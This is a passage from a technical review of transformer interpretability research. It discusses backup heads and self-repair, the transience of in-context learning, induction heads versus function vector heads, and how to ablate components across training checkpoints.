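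Another possible cause of backups is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. Spare components would help a network keep working when dropout disables others. Wang and colleagues suspected this was the cause in GPT-2, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. McDougall and colleagues likewise found copy suppression in models trained without it. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it could still add backups in models that use it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself may occasionally break a component, a "natural dropout" that would encourage spares in the same way.

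Repair can also increase with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that as a model trained further on the name task, the self-repair of head 9.9 grew steadily until it changed abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit had added backups. If so, those backups would be components new to the task, not ones that once had the main role in it. But the measurement covers the total repair of one head, which could also have grown because copy suppression or the LayerNorm effect became stronger.

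The explanations make different predictions about earlier checkpoints.

| Explanation | What earlier checkpoints should show |
|---|---|
| Leftover | The backup once had a large ablation effect on the task, and lost it as the present leading heads gained theirs |
| Dropout | The backup never led, and a matching run without dropout has fewer or weaker backups |
| Copy suppression | Repair grows as the suppressing heads develop, and these heads oppose the right name throughout |
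| Iterative inference | The backup moves names on some text from the time it forms, but goes quiet on this task whenever an earlier head supplies the name |
| Normalisation | Repair occurs whenever an ablation shortens the stream, with no particular head taking over |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Iterative inference and the leftover hypothesis are especially hard to separate, because a head in a later layer might be the first to learn to move names, and might lead until a head in an earlier layer develops. A backup head that never led would be evidence against the leftover hypothesis but not against iterative inference.

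Only the mutual correction between layers has been tracked over training. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it in OLMo 7B after 5% of training. It had begun to appear by 21%, then strengthened and spread despite weight decay. Any self-repair from this source therefore develops as training goes on and is not a remnant of early training.

### Heads do change places

The leftover hypothesis requires that heads sometimes lose a leading role to other heads, and there is good evidence that they do. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped behaving like one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which promotes the next item in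 a series, weakened near the end of training, just as a head in another layer began to do the same thing.

The model's performance and algorithm hardly changed during these handovers. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues measured how much the name task depended on each step of the circuit. Name movers and copy-suppression heads together accounted for over 70% of the direct effect on the output, whichever heads filled those roles at the time. Circuit attributions from two checkpoints can therefore both be right about the algorithm but list different heads.

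The hypothesis that backups are leftovers is plausible but untested, as no published study appears to have traced a known backup to an earlier leading role. Gong and colleagues identified backups only in finished models. Tigges and colleagues followed heads that gained and lost roles, but did not test whether heads that lost their roles became backups. They think self-repair may have kept performance steady during the handovers, but leave that question to future work.

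Head 6 in layer 4 would be a good place to start. It had stopped moving names in the intact model by 30 billion tokens, but it could still be a backup, since a backup would also be inactive while the heads that replaced it were working. A researcher could load a later checkpoint, ablate the current name movers and see whether the head starts copying names again. Pythia's developers have published 154 checkpoints for each model, so the experiment needs no new training. If the head did resume copying, it would be the first backup documented to have been a primary head earlier in training. If it didn't, the likelier explanation would be that training had overwritten it or given it another function.

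## What happens to attributions when a new mechanism reuses an old one's parts?

Training can also give old parts a new function. The best-studied example is a small transformer that first learned to copy answers from its input, then switched to a strategy that relies partly on memory, using the same second-layer heads for both. Ablating these heads late in training shows that they still matter, so they are not vestigial. But a list of the important components would look much the same before and after the switch, so it would not show that the network had changed its method.

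Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can be temporary. A network learns in context when it picks up an association from the examples in its input, without any change to its weights. They trained transformers on data that the models could also handle by memorising. In-context learning appeared and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a network small enough to analyse in detail.

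### Two strategies for one task

The network has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. It receives two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a third character, the query, whose label it must predict. The characters come from the standard Omniglot dataset, which the researchers enlarged with flips and rotations to 12,800 training classes of 20 drawings each. One of the first two characters always belongs to the query's class, and each class keeps the same label throughout training.

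The network can find the answer either by copying the label that follows the matching character, as an induction head would, or by memorising which label goes with which class. Both methods work on every training sequence, so training accuracy can't show which one the network uses. Singh and colleagues built four test sets to tell the two methods apart. In the examples below, class X had label 24 in training, Y had 25 and Z had 26.

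| Test set | Example | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | X 0, Y 1, then X | Copying from the context (answer 0) |
| In-weights | Y 25, Z 26, then X | Pure memory (answer 24) |
| Hybrid | Y 24, Z 26, then X | Memory that selects a label from the context (answer 24) |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24, then X | Which strategy dominates: copying gives 25, memory gives 24 |

The network barely learned to answer from memory alone. Even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, it scored only 0.08% on the in-weights test, where guessing scores about 0.008%. Instead, it learned a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network has memorised the query's label, but can produce it reliably only if that label appears somewhere in the context. For the other three tests, they count only the network's choice between the two labels in the context, so guessing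 scores 50%.

In-context learning came first and dominated the flip test. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, it coexisted with memorisation, and the network's answers on the flip test shifted from the label in the context to the memorised one. In-context learning then disappeared. An ablation during the overlap can therefore give different results on different test sets. In checkpoints around the peak of in-context learning, removing three first-layer heads reduced accuracy on the in-context test to chance.

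### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints of the same run to find out which part of the network had changed. Zhang, Bengio and Singer used an early version of this method in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), where they restored one layer of a trained image classifier to an earlier state and left the rest unchanged. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) applied it to single convolutional modules, most of which could be restored to an earlier state without much harm.

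| Part of the network held fixed | Result |
|---|---|
| Second layer and unembedding, from the end of training | After the flat opening phase, every checkpoint behaved as it originally had, including the rise and fall of in-context learning |
| Embedding and first layer, from a chosen checkpoint | Behaviour stopped changing from that checkpoint onward |

The second layer had therefore settled before the switch between strategies, so the change was in the embedding, the first layer, or both. The swap moved them together and can't separate their effects, but attention patterns suggest the change was in the first layer. During in-context learning, first-layer heads at a label's position attended to the character before the label, and later they attended to the label itself.

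The first strategy is therefore the usual induction circuit. In the hybrid strategy, the first layer processes each label on its own, and the second-layer head attends to the label that belonged to the query's class during training and copies it, wherever it appears. To confirm the copying step, the researchers forced each second-layer head to attend more to one label or the other, and the network almost always answered with the favored label.

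### What the network needs and what the strategy needs

Singh and colleagues next tested how the finished network uses its first layer. A second-layer head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from the available positions, which determines where it attends, and then copies value vectors from those positions. The researchers removed the first layer's contribution to the queries, keys and values in turn and measured accuracy on the hybrid test.

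| What loses first-layer input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| The network's output (direct route only) | 98.5% |
| Second-layer queries | 95.4% |
| Second-layer values | 59.3% |
| Second-layer keys | 57.5% |

A one-layer model trained on the same data learned the hybrid strategy just as well, so it would be wrong to conclude that the strategy needs two layers. The two-layer network depends on connections that the strategy does not require.

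A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose a label has the vector $x$, and every first-layer head at its position attends only to that position. Together the heads add $Mx$, where $M$ is a fixed matrix, so the second layer computes the key

$$k = W_K(x + Mx) = W_K(I+M)\,x.$$

A one-layer network could store the product $W_K(I+M)$ as its key matrix and compute the same key directly from $x$. In the two-layer network, training adjusted $W_K$ to work with $(I+M)x$, so removing the first layer gives $W_K$ the wrong input. The same argument applies to the values. It ignores normalisation and assumes that first-layer heads attend only to their own position, which real heads only approximate, but it shows that a trained network can depend on a connection that its algorithm doesn't need.

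The two lowest accuracies also overstate what the first layer contributes. With every attention head in both layers removed, the network still scored 62.5%, because it had memorised a slight preference for the right label. Removing only the first layer's input to the keys, or only its input to the values, reduced accuracy below that level. The second-layer heads were probably pushing the network towards wrong answers because their input no longer resembled anything from training, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing.

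Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme case of a network depending on something it didn't need. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, they could reset any layer except the first to its starting weights with little loss of accuracy. Giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. Like the new weights, the starting weights contained no information about digits, but the other layers had adapted to those particular random values.

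As with class selectivity, testing whether a task requires a part means training a network without it. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) found in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that networks with only one working second-layer head still learned a related copying task almost perfectly, though more slowly than a network with all eight. The answer also depends on the task. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 152-layer ResNet without most of its residual blocks, its error rose only from 8.54% to 9.23% on CIFAR-10, but from 31.74% to 41.50% on ImageNet.

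In-context learning probably does need two layers. The one-layer model never learned it, and Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer can perform induction on $n$ tokens only if

$$h \times m \times p \ge C n$$

for some positive constant $C$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the bits of precision. Two layers can manage with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows only as $\log n$. The theorem is about long inputs, however. The character task has five tokens and the network has 8 heads and 64 dimensions, so here the evidence is the failed training run rather than the proof.

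### Heads that pass the induction test

A common test for induction in this kind of task subtracts a head's attention to the wrong label in the context from its attention to the right one. Induction heads and hybrid heads score the same on an ordinary training sequence. If the context is "X 24, Y 25" and the query is X, an induction head attends to 24 because 24 follows X, and a hybrid head attends to 24 because it has learned that X's label is 24.

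By the end of training, the second-layer heads put about 0.8 of their attention on the memorised label. On ordinary sequences that gives an induction score of at least 0.6, even though the network no longer learns in context. Singh and colleagues avoided mistaking this high score for in-context learning by using flip sequences, on which the score rose during in-context learning and then became negative. The repeated random tokens that Olsson and colleagues used should also help, since random pairings give a network little to memorise. The test has to include inputs on which the candidate strategies give different answers.

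Circuit attributions have the same problem. In both strategies, second-layer heads copy a label and depend on the first layer for their keys and values. A diagram of components and connections could therefore be accurate at both times but would not distinguish the two strategies unless it also specified what the first layer attends to.

In a second small model, both layers changed roles. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer attention-only network on sequences in which the same item can have a different label in each of three tasks. The network had to infer the task from four examples, and it went through three stages during training.

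| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself |
| About 75% | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself |
| 100% | Each label attends to its item | Query attends to the labels |

Attention to the labels moved from the first layer to the second, so a researcher who identified the first layer's function when the network's accuracy was 75% would have been wrong about the finished network. Minegishi and colleagues inferred the stages mainly from attention patterns, which closely matched the jumps in accuracy. They did not swap layers between checkpoints.

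In larger models, researchers have more often found the reverse, with new heads taking over an existing behaviour. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared the first induction heads to appear in three models of about a billion parameters with those in the finished models. Of all the heads in either set, only about a third were in both. In one of the three models, OLMo, the sets differed only because heads joined later, but in the other two, some early heads also dropped out. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed the heads that carry singular or plural information for grammatical agreement. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 led early on, but a head in layer 13 had overtaken them by step 18,000. A stable list of heads doesn't show that the mechanism has stayed the same, and neither does stable behaviour.

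### Is the extra dependence a leftover?

The network learned in context first, which probably requires two layers, but its later hybrid strategy doesn't. The finished network's reliance on its first layer could therefore be left over from the earlier strategy. If so, a network that never learned in context should rely on its first layer much less.

Singh and colleagues trained networks of this kind only on sequences that the hybrid strategy could solve. They then froze the second layer and unembedding from various checkpoints and trained the rest of the network on data that only in-context learning could solve. Weights from checkpoints between 9.8 million and 31.5 million training sequences allowed the network to learn in context. Earlier and later weights did not, and an ordinary network trained from scratch on the same data stayed stuck for a long time.

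A second layer suited to in-context learning can therefore develop in a network that has never used the earlier strategy, which counts against treating the shared second layer as a product of that strategy. The source of the reliance on the first layer is still unclear, because no key, value or query ablations were reported for these networks. A second layer could be useful for in-context learning even if its own strategy doesn't need input from the first layer.

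A cleaner test could use a network from another of their experiments, which was trained on the ordinary data but with its first-layer heads prevented from attending to the previous token. In-context learning never appeared in this network, and the hybrid strategy developed on nearly the same schedule. Repeating the key and value ablations on it would isolate the effect of history, since the data and the number of layers are the same. If accuracy again fell below 60%, the reliance would not be a leftover from in-context learning. If it stayed near 98%, in-context learning would be the likely cause of the reliance.

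There is one hint that a network's training history matters. A second layer taken from the network at the end of ordinary training still helped a new network learn in context quickly, but second layers taken late in the hybrid-only runs did not. The ordinary network may have kept this compatibility from its earlier strategy. But it could also have kept it because its training data still allowed in-context learning, and Singh and colleagues think the hybrid-only networks specialised too far.

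Even if the reliance on the first layer does come from the earlier strategy, it would not be vestigial, because cutting it ruins the network's performance. A better candidate is the first-layer heads' direct connection to the output in the 2024 study's networks, which contributed early in training but did almost nothing by the end. The heads still affected the output through the second layer, so only their direct connection had gone out of use.

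### A loss function in which one part vanishes

Singh and colleagues condense their explanation into a toy model with four vectors, trained by gradient descent on

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The starred vectors are the targets. $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a product is right only when all its vectors fit together.

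The first bracket is a small constant $\mu$ plus the error of in-context learning, which uses $a$, $b$ and $c$. The next factor is the error of the hybrid strategy, which uses $d$, $b$ and $c$. The shared vectors $b$ and $c$ stand for the second layer, while $a$ and $d$ stand for the two competing uses of the first layer. Because the two factors multiply, either strategy can lower the loss, but only the hybrid strategy can bring the product to zero, since the first bracket never falls below $\mu$. The last term penalises the network for having $a$ and $d$ at the same time.

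In the simulations, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have 20 entries each and $d$ has 160, which makes $d$ slower to learn. In-context learning therefore forms first, using $b$ and $c$. Then $d$ grows and the penalty drives $a$ to zero, while $b$ and $c$ persist because the hybrid strategy uses them. None of the four is vestigial at the end, since $a$ is gone and the others still work.

This outcome depends on the penalty. Once the hybrid strategy is perfect, the gradient on $a$ is $2\alpha\lVert d\rVert^2 a$, which shrinks $a$ steadily. If $\alpha$ were zero, that gradient would be zero too, and $a$ would stay where it was. It would then look like a leftover, but it would also be a backup. With $\mu = 0.1$ and each target product scaled to size 1, the equation gives these losses:

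| Removed from the toy model with $\alpha = 0$ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| $a$ | 0 |
| $d$ | 0.1 |
| $a$ and $d$ | 1.1 |

An old mechanism that training leaves intact can become a backup for the mechanism that replaced it. The leftover hypothesis explains backup heads this way.

The toy model predicted that in-context learning should last when $\mu = 0$, because it forms first and is just as good in the long run. To make copying from context easier in the real network, Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for the query and its matching character in the context, instead of two different drawings from the same class. In-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, although it had not faded completely in the comparison run either.

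Competition between $a$ and $d$ is an assumption of the model, which doesn't explain why it occurs. A single head can't give all its attention to both the previous token and the current one, but eight heads could be split between the two. Competing mechanisms also don't have to share parts. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes competition in an even simpler transformer, where three directions in the weights supported in-context learning and a separate fourth supported memorised answers.

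*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains the fading of in-context learning without competing mechanisms. On this account, a network trained on a limited number of tasks is always approaching the memorising solution, and a rough early version of that solution happens to resemble the general one. In-context learning would then fade as the approximation improves, with no old circuit to leave parts behind. That may be true of some tasks, but in the character network, the layer swaps and attention patterns are good evidence that the first layer changed what it does.

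### Dividing the credit for a reused circuit

A larger model shows how hard it is to assign credit when parts depend on each other. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a 127-million-parameter language model on 100 million words of English, then replaced its tokenizer, embeddings and output matrix and trained it on new English text. The second stage reused the induction heads from the first. Across three second-stage runs from the same starting model, the sets of induction heads overlapped by 83% on average, compared with 0% for runs from the same random start.

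The researchers measured how much of the first stage's benefit each part carried after 30 million words of new text, as a percentage of the full benefit. In one test, they copied parts into an otherwise random network. In another, they gave the same parts new random weights in the pretrained network.

| Parts | Benefit when copied alone | Benefit left after randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
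| Two previous-token and four induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| Layer 0 and those six heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

Layer 0 gets 14% of the credit under the first method and 70% under the second. The two groups accounted for 14% and 15% separately but 79% together, so neither has a fixed share. A circuit attribution given in percentages therefore has to include the method used to measure them.

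The heads depended on layer 0 largely for a constant input. Zeroing that layer's MLP cut the main previous-token head's score from 0.99 to 0.03, but replacing the MLP's output with its average gave a score of 1.00. Fittschen and colleagues then built an induction circuit by hand in a random network, using measurements from the pretrained model but none of its weights. After 30 million words of training, this network had a median perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the pretrained model and 88.4 for a randomly initialized one. The second stage had depended on the first stage's particular heads, but another circuit with the same function worked just as well.

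## Do induction heads still drive few-shot learning once other heads take over?

In language models with more than about a billion parameters, few-shot learning (picking up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt) seems to depend mainly on heads other than induction heads. Removing induction heads lowers these models' few-shot accuracy only slightly, provided the researcher keeps the few that also support few-shot learning. The models still use induction heads to copy text and to predict tokens late in a document, so these heads are not vestigial. They also differ from the second-layer heads in the character network, which the network reused for a new strategy.

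### The original claim

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning by how much easier prediction becomes as a text goes on, comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference and usually write it as

$$\text{TLD} = L_{50} - L_{500},$$

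so that a higher value means the model gains more from the extra context.

In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved sharply during a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted to that time too. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the improvement. They called their evidence strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only correlational for large ones.

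They preferred this measure to few-shot accuracy because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected the two measures to agree on average. Much of the later disagreement comes from that expectation.

### Function vector heads

An induction head can't complete the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" with "small", which doesn't appear in it. A function vector (FV) head can help because its output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, which here is to give the opposite word.

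Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models, from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to Llama 2 with 7 billion. They scored induction with the same kind of repeated-token test that Olsson and colleagues used, but measured only where each head attends.

The FV score comes from an intervention. For each task, the researchers averaged a head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average output $\bar a$ in place of the head's own. The score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

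$$S_{FV} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head output} = \bar a) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

A high score shows that a head's output can help restore performance on the task, but testing whether the head is necessary requires a separate ablation.

Yin and Steinhardt defined induction heads and FV heads as the top 2% of heads on the corresponding score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was only 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the FV heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the FV score.

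This correlation can distort an ablation study even when the two groups don't overlap. In a model with 1,000 heads, the top 20 induction heads and the top 20 FV heads might have none in common. But a researcher who removes the top 100 heads by induction score will probably also remove many of the top 20 FV heads.

### Ablation with exclusion

To separate the two contributions, Yin and Steinhardt used what they call ablation with exclusion:

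1. Score every head for induction and for FV behaviour.
2. Mark the top 2% on each score.
3. To remove $n$ induction heads, go down the induction ranking and skip any head in the FV top 2%, until $n$ heads have been selected.
4. Replace their outputs with averages and measure few-shot accuracy.
5. Do the reverse for FV heads, skipping the top 2% for induction, and compare both results with removing $n$ random heads.

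An invented example shows why step 3 matters. Suppose that two of the ten highest-ranked induction heads are also FV heads, and that removing either one lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. Removing any other head lowers it by half a point, and the effects are additive.

| Ten heads removed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Top ten by induction score | 2 × 10 + 8 × 0.5 = 24 points |
| Top ten by induction score, skipping the two FV heads | 10 × 0.5 = 5 points |
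| Ten ordinary heads | 10 × 0.5 = 5 points |

In the first row, the induction heads average 2.4 points, nearly five times as much as ordinary heads, but eight of the ten are no more important than an ordinary head.

The real results followed this pattern. The researchers removed between 1% and 20% of heads and tested accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Without exclusion, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but less than removing FV heads. With exclusion, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap between the effects of removing induction heads and FV heads widened with model size, and in the smallest model the effects were similar. The broad findings also held under zero ablation and when the researchers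 replaced a head's output with that of another head.

The comparison with random heads is a little weaker than it looks. Removing random heads also does some damage, so induction heads could do no better than random heads in this test and still have an effect. Yin and Steinhardt's description also suggests that the random sets could include FV heads. A random 20% of heads would contain about a fifth of the best FV heads on average, whereas the induction sets contained none. If removing either kind of set did equal damage, the induction heads in those sets may matter somewhat more than other non-FV heads.

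Excluding the mixed heads also can't show which of their properties matters. It removes their effect from the induction total, but that effect could still come partly from induction. A more precise test would leave these heads in place and block only their attention to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one.

Removing a group of heads can also have little effect because its members work against each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this among candidate FV heads in three Pythia models, on tasks that required inferring a rule from four examples. Some heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it. In one case, zeroing the supporters lowered the right answer's log-probability advantage by 0.25 nats, zeroing the suppressors raised it by 0.29, and zeroing both left it unchanged. Removing only the suppressors raised accuracy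 from 54.6% to 61.4%. Nobody has reported the same split among the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt removed, but their group ablations could not have revealed it.

### Studies that find a larger role

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. In Llama-3-8B, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores substantially lowered performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks, while removing random heads did much less harm. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results partly to mixed heads, which earlier studies did not exclude. The choice of tasks could also matter, since recognising a repeated pattern is closer to what induction heads do than naming a country's capital.

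The same two issues affect Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, or on text mixed with short random sequences that were immediately repeated forwards, backwards or in either direction. All models of a given size had the same amount of computation. The researchers then removed the top-scoring induction heads in every layer and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks, many of which involve selecting or altering part of the input. These are the relative changes in average score for the largest models:

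| Training text | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward repeats | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With backward repeats | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | −8.7% | −4.0% |

This is weaker evidence than it seems that induction heads matter in a model of 1 billion parameters. Sabry and Belz did not exclude FV heads from the ablation, so mixed heads could account for much of the damage. Their selection rule also picked heads that barely perform induction. Two per cent of a layer's 24 heads is less than one head, so they took one from each of the 30 layers. In the model trained on ordinary text, only 12 of those 30 heads had a positive induction score.

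Sabry and Belz conclude more broadly that training can make a mechanism more visible without making the model rely on it. The principle is sound, but their evidence is mixed. The added repeats produced slightly more induction heads in the two smaller models, and removing those heads did less damage than in models trained on ordinary text. However, the measurements were noisy at the smallest size, where removing random heads *improved* one model's score by 17%. Among the largest models, those trained on ordinary text had stronger induction heads and relied on them more.

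### Later tokens and exact copying

When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations using the token-loss difference, the ranking reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing FV heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads can therefore help a model use a long text even if they matter little for few-shot accuracy.

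Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three other models. One was an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters, another was grown from four layers to 36 by repeatedly copying some of its layers, and the third ran one block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but reduced the token-loss difference less.

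The token-loss difference, however, does not capture damage that is equal at both positions. Suppose removing FV heads raises the loss by 0.10 on both the 50th and the 500th token, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.01 on the 50th and 0.06 on the 500th. The difference stays the same without the FV heads and falls by 0.05 without the induction heads, even though removing the FV heads does more damage at both positions.

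Kapl and colleagues therefore also measured the loss at each position after removing 9% of heads. The damage from removing FV heads soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing through the text. In the copied-layer and repeated-block models, removing induction heads eventually did more damage than removing FV heads, but in the ordinary model it never did. These two models also relied more on induction heads for few-shot tasks when Kapl and colleagues removed larger numbers of heads. How much induction heads matter for few-shot learning thus depends on how a model was built as well as on its size.

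The clearest evidence that induction heads still work comes from exact copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy the meaning of whole words. When the token-copying heads were removed from Llama 2 7B, one of the models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, it could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate words and give synonyms. With 32 of these heads removed, it paraphrased an English sentence it was asked to repeat. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

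The model could still copy lists of ordinary English words after either kind of head was removed, because it could use the other kind. The token-copying heads are still needed to repeat random tokens, but a researcher who tested them only on translation or familiar words could conclude that they were leftovers. An induction head may therefore have become unnecessary for few-shot learning while remaining essential for verbatim copying.

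### Did FV heads begin as induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads of seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at about step 16,000. Earlier in training, many of the heads that became the strongest FV heads had induction scores as high as those of the specialised induction heads, but these scores fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no final induction head that had once been a strong FV head.

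Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is a simple mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function vector (FV) mechanism, which then replaces it. This fits the evidence that induction appears first and that heads change from induction to FV but not back, though some FV heads never had high induction scores. The second is that FV heads combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall as their attention is divided. If so, FV heads with little induction behaviour should be less useful, yet removing them still hurt few-shot accuracy substantially, which Yin and Steinhardt regard as a significant problem for this conjecture. Neither conjecture explains every FV head, and different heads may have developed in different ways.

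Feucht and colleagues found some similar evidence in another model, OLMo-2-7B, where some of the heads that copy whole words had earlier been good at copying single tokens. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing the precursor idea by removing induction heads during training. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing most of the training signal for forming them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model normally, except that they excluded from the loss any token that completed a pair already seen in the text, which was 31.7% of tokens. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in an ordinary model.

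At step 5,000, the altered model could repeat random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens left accuracy at 93.5%, so the choice of tokens caused the drop. By the end of training, the altered model was also much worse at few-shot tasks whose answers appear in the prompt. It scored 19.1% at choosing the first of three items, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

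The result was very different on 34 tasks whose answers the model must supply itself, where the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues prevented this, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. FV heads still formed, and removing them hurt performance on these tasks more than removing the heads with the highest induction scores.

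FV heads can therefore develop without a large set of strong induction heads. A weaker version of the precursor idea remains possible, because the altered model still had some induction behaviour and because FV heads may usually grow out of induction heads in ordinary training, even if they can form without them. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, though two further pairs of runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

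The experiment also raises doubts about whether induction heads ever drove this kind of few-shot learning. When the right answer was absent from the examples, the altered and ordinary models began to improve at similar times. Induction heads had seemed the obvious early cause because, in the Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time they appeared, long before FV heads did.

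Calling an induction head vestigial for few-shot learning requires evidence that removing it earlier in training lowered few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt ablated only finished models, which doesn't provide that evidence. Repeating their ablations on Pythia checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 could provide it. Each ablation would be run once including the heads that later became FV heads and once excluding them, because those heads were among the strongest induction heads at the time.

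## How can ablation across checkpoints identify a leftover?

Ablating a component at a series of checkpoints shows when it began to affect a behaviour and when it stopped. If the effect disappears but the component still looks as if it performs its original function, it is a candidate leftover. A backup component can show the same pattern, so the researcher also has to ablate the candidate together with the parts that could compensate for its loss. In the best-known study of this kind, which followed neurons that detect German, the neuron that mattered most at the end of training had been a good German detector long before ablating it had much effect.

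### What to record at each checkpoint

At each checkpoint $t$, the researcher records a component's structural score $S_t(c)$ and its ablation effect $E_t(c)$, measured as the rise in loss. The inputs, the performance measure and the type of ablation must stay the same across checkpoints. Switching from zero to mean ablation partway through, for example, could make $E_t$ fall even if the component had not changed. With mean ablation, the researcher should recompute the average at each checkpoint, because a value from step 1,000 may be unlike anything the network produces at step 100,000.

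The choice of structural score also affects which heads are marked as inactive. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each of their 12 scores for inactivity to mark about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Of the heads marked by at least one of the two scores that agreed best, only 58% were marked by both. They also tried dividing each head's score by the average for its layer, because typical sizes vary greatly between layers. The same correction makes sense across checkpoints, since typical sizes also change during training.

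The researcher should choose candidates at one checkpoint and then follow those same components, unlike Ranadive and colleagues, who ranked channels again at each epoch. If components are chosen for their large effects, some will have ranked high partly by luck, and their effects will look smaller at the next measurement even if nothing has changed. Measuring the chosen components on new examples, as Huang did, guards against this.

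Control components show how much damage an arbitrary ablation does at each checkpoint. Huang drew 1,000 control sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the candidate set. If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as much damage as the candidates, the estimated probability of getting such a large effect by chance is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

None of the 1,000 sets matched Huang's candidates, which gives $p \approx 0.001$.

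A stricter comparison uses controls that resemble the candidates. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, selected heads that pushed Pythia 160M towards the wrong name early in training. They then built 200 control sets from heads in the same layers with similar attention, output size and other properties. Replacing the selected heads' outputs changed the logit difference by 1.09, while no control set changed it by more than 0.06. In a second copy of the model that they trained separately, the selected heads changed it by 0.319 and the highest control value was 0.316. Matched controls can show that a component once contributed more than its matched properties would predict. They are less suitable for defining "no effect", because some of them may be functional components.

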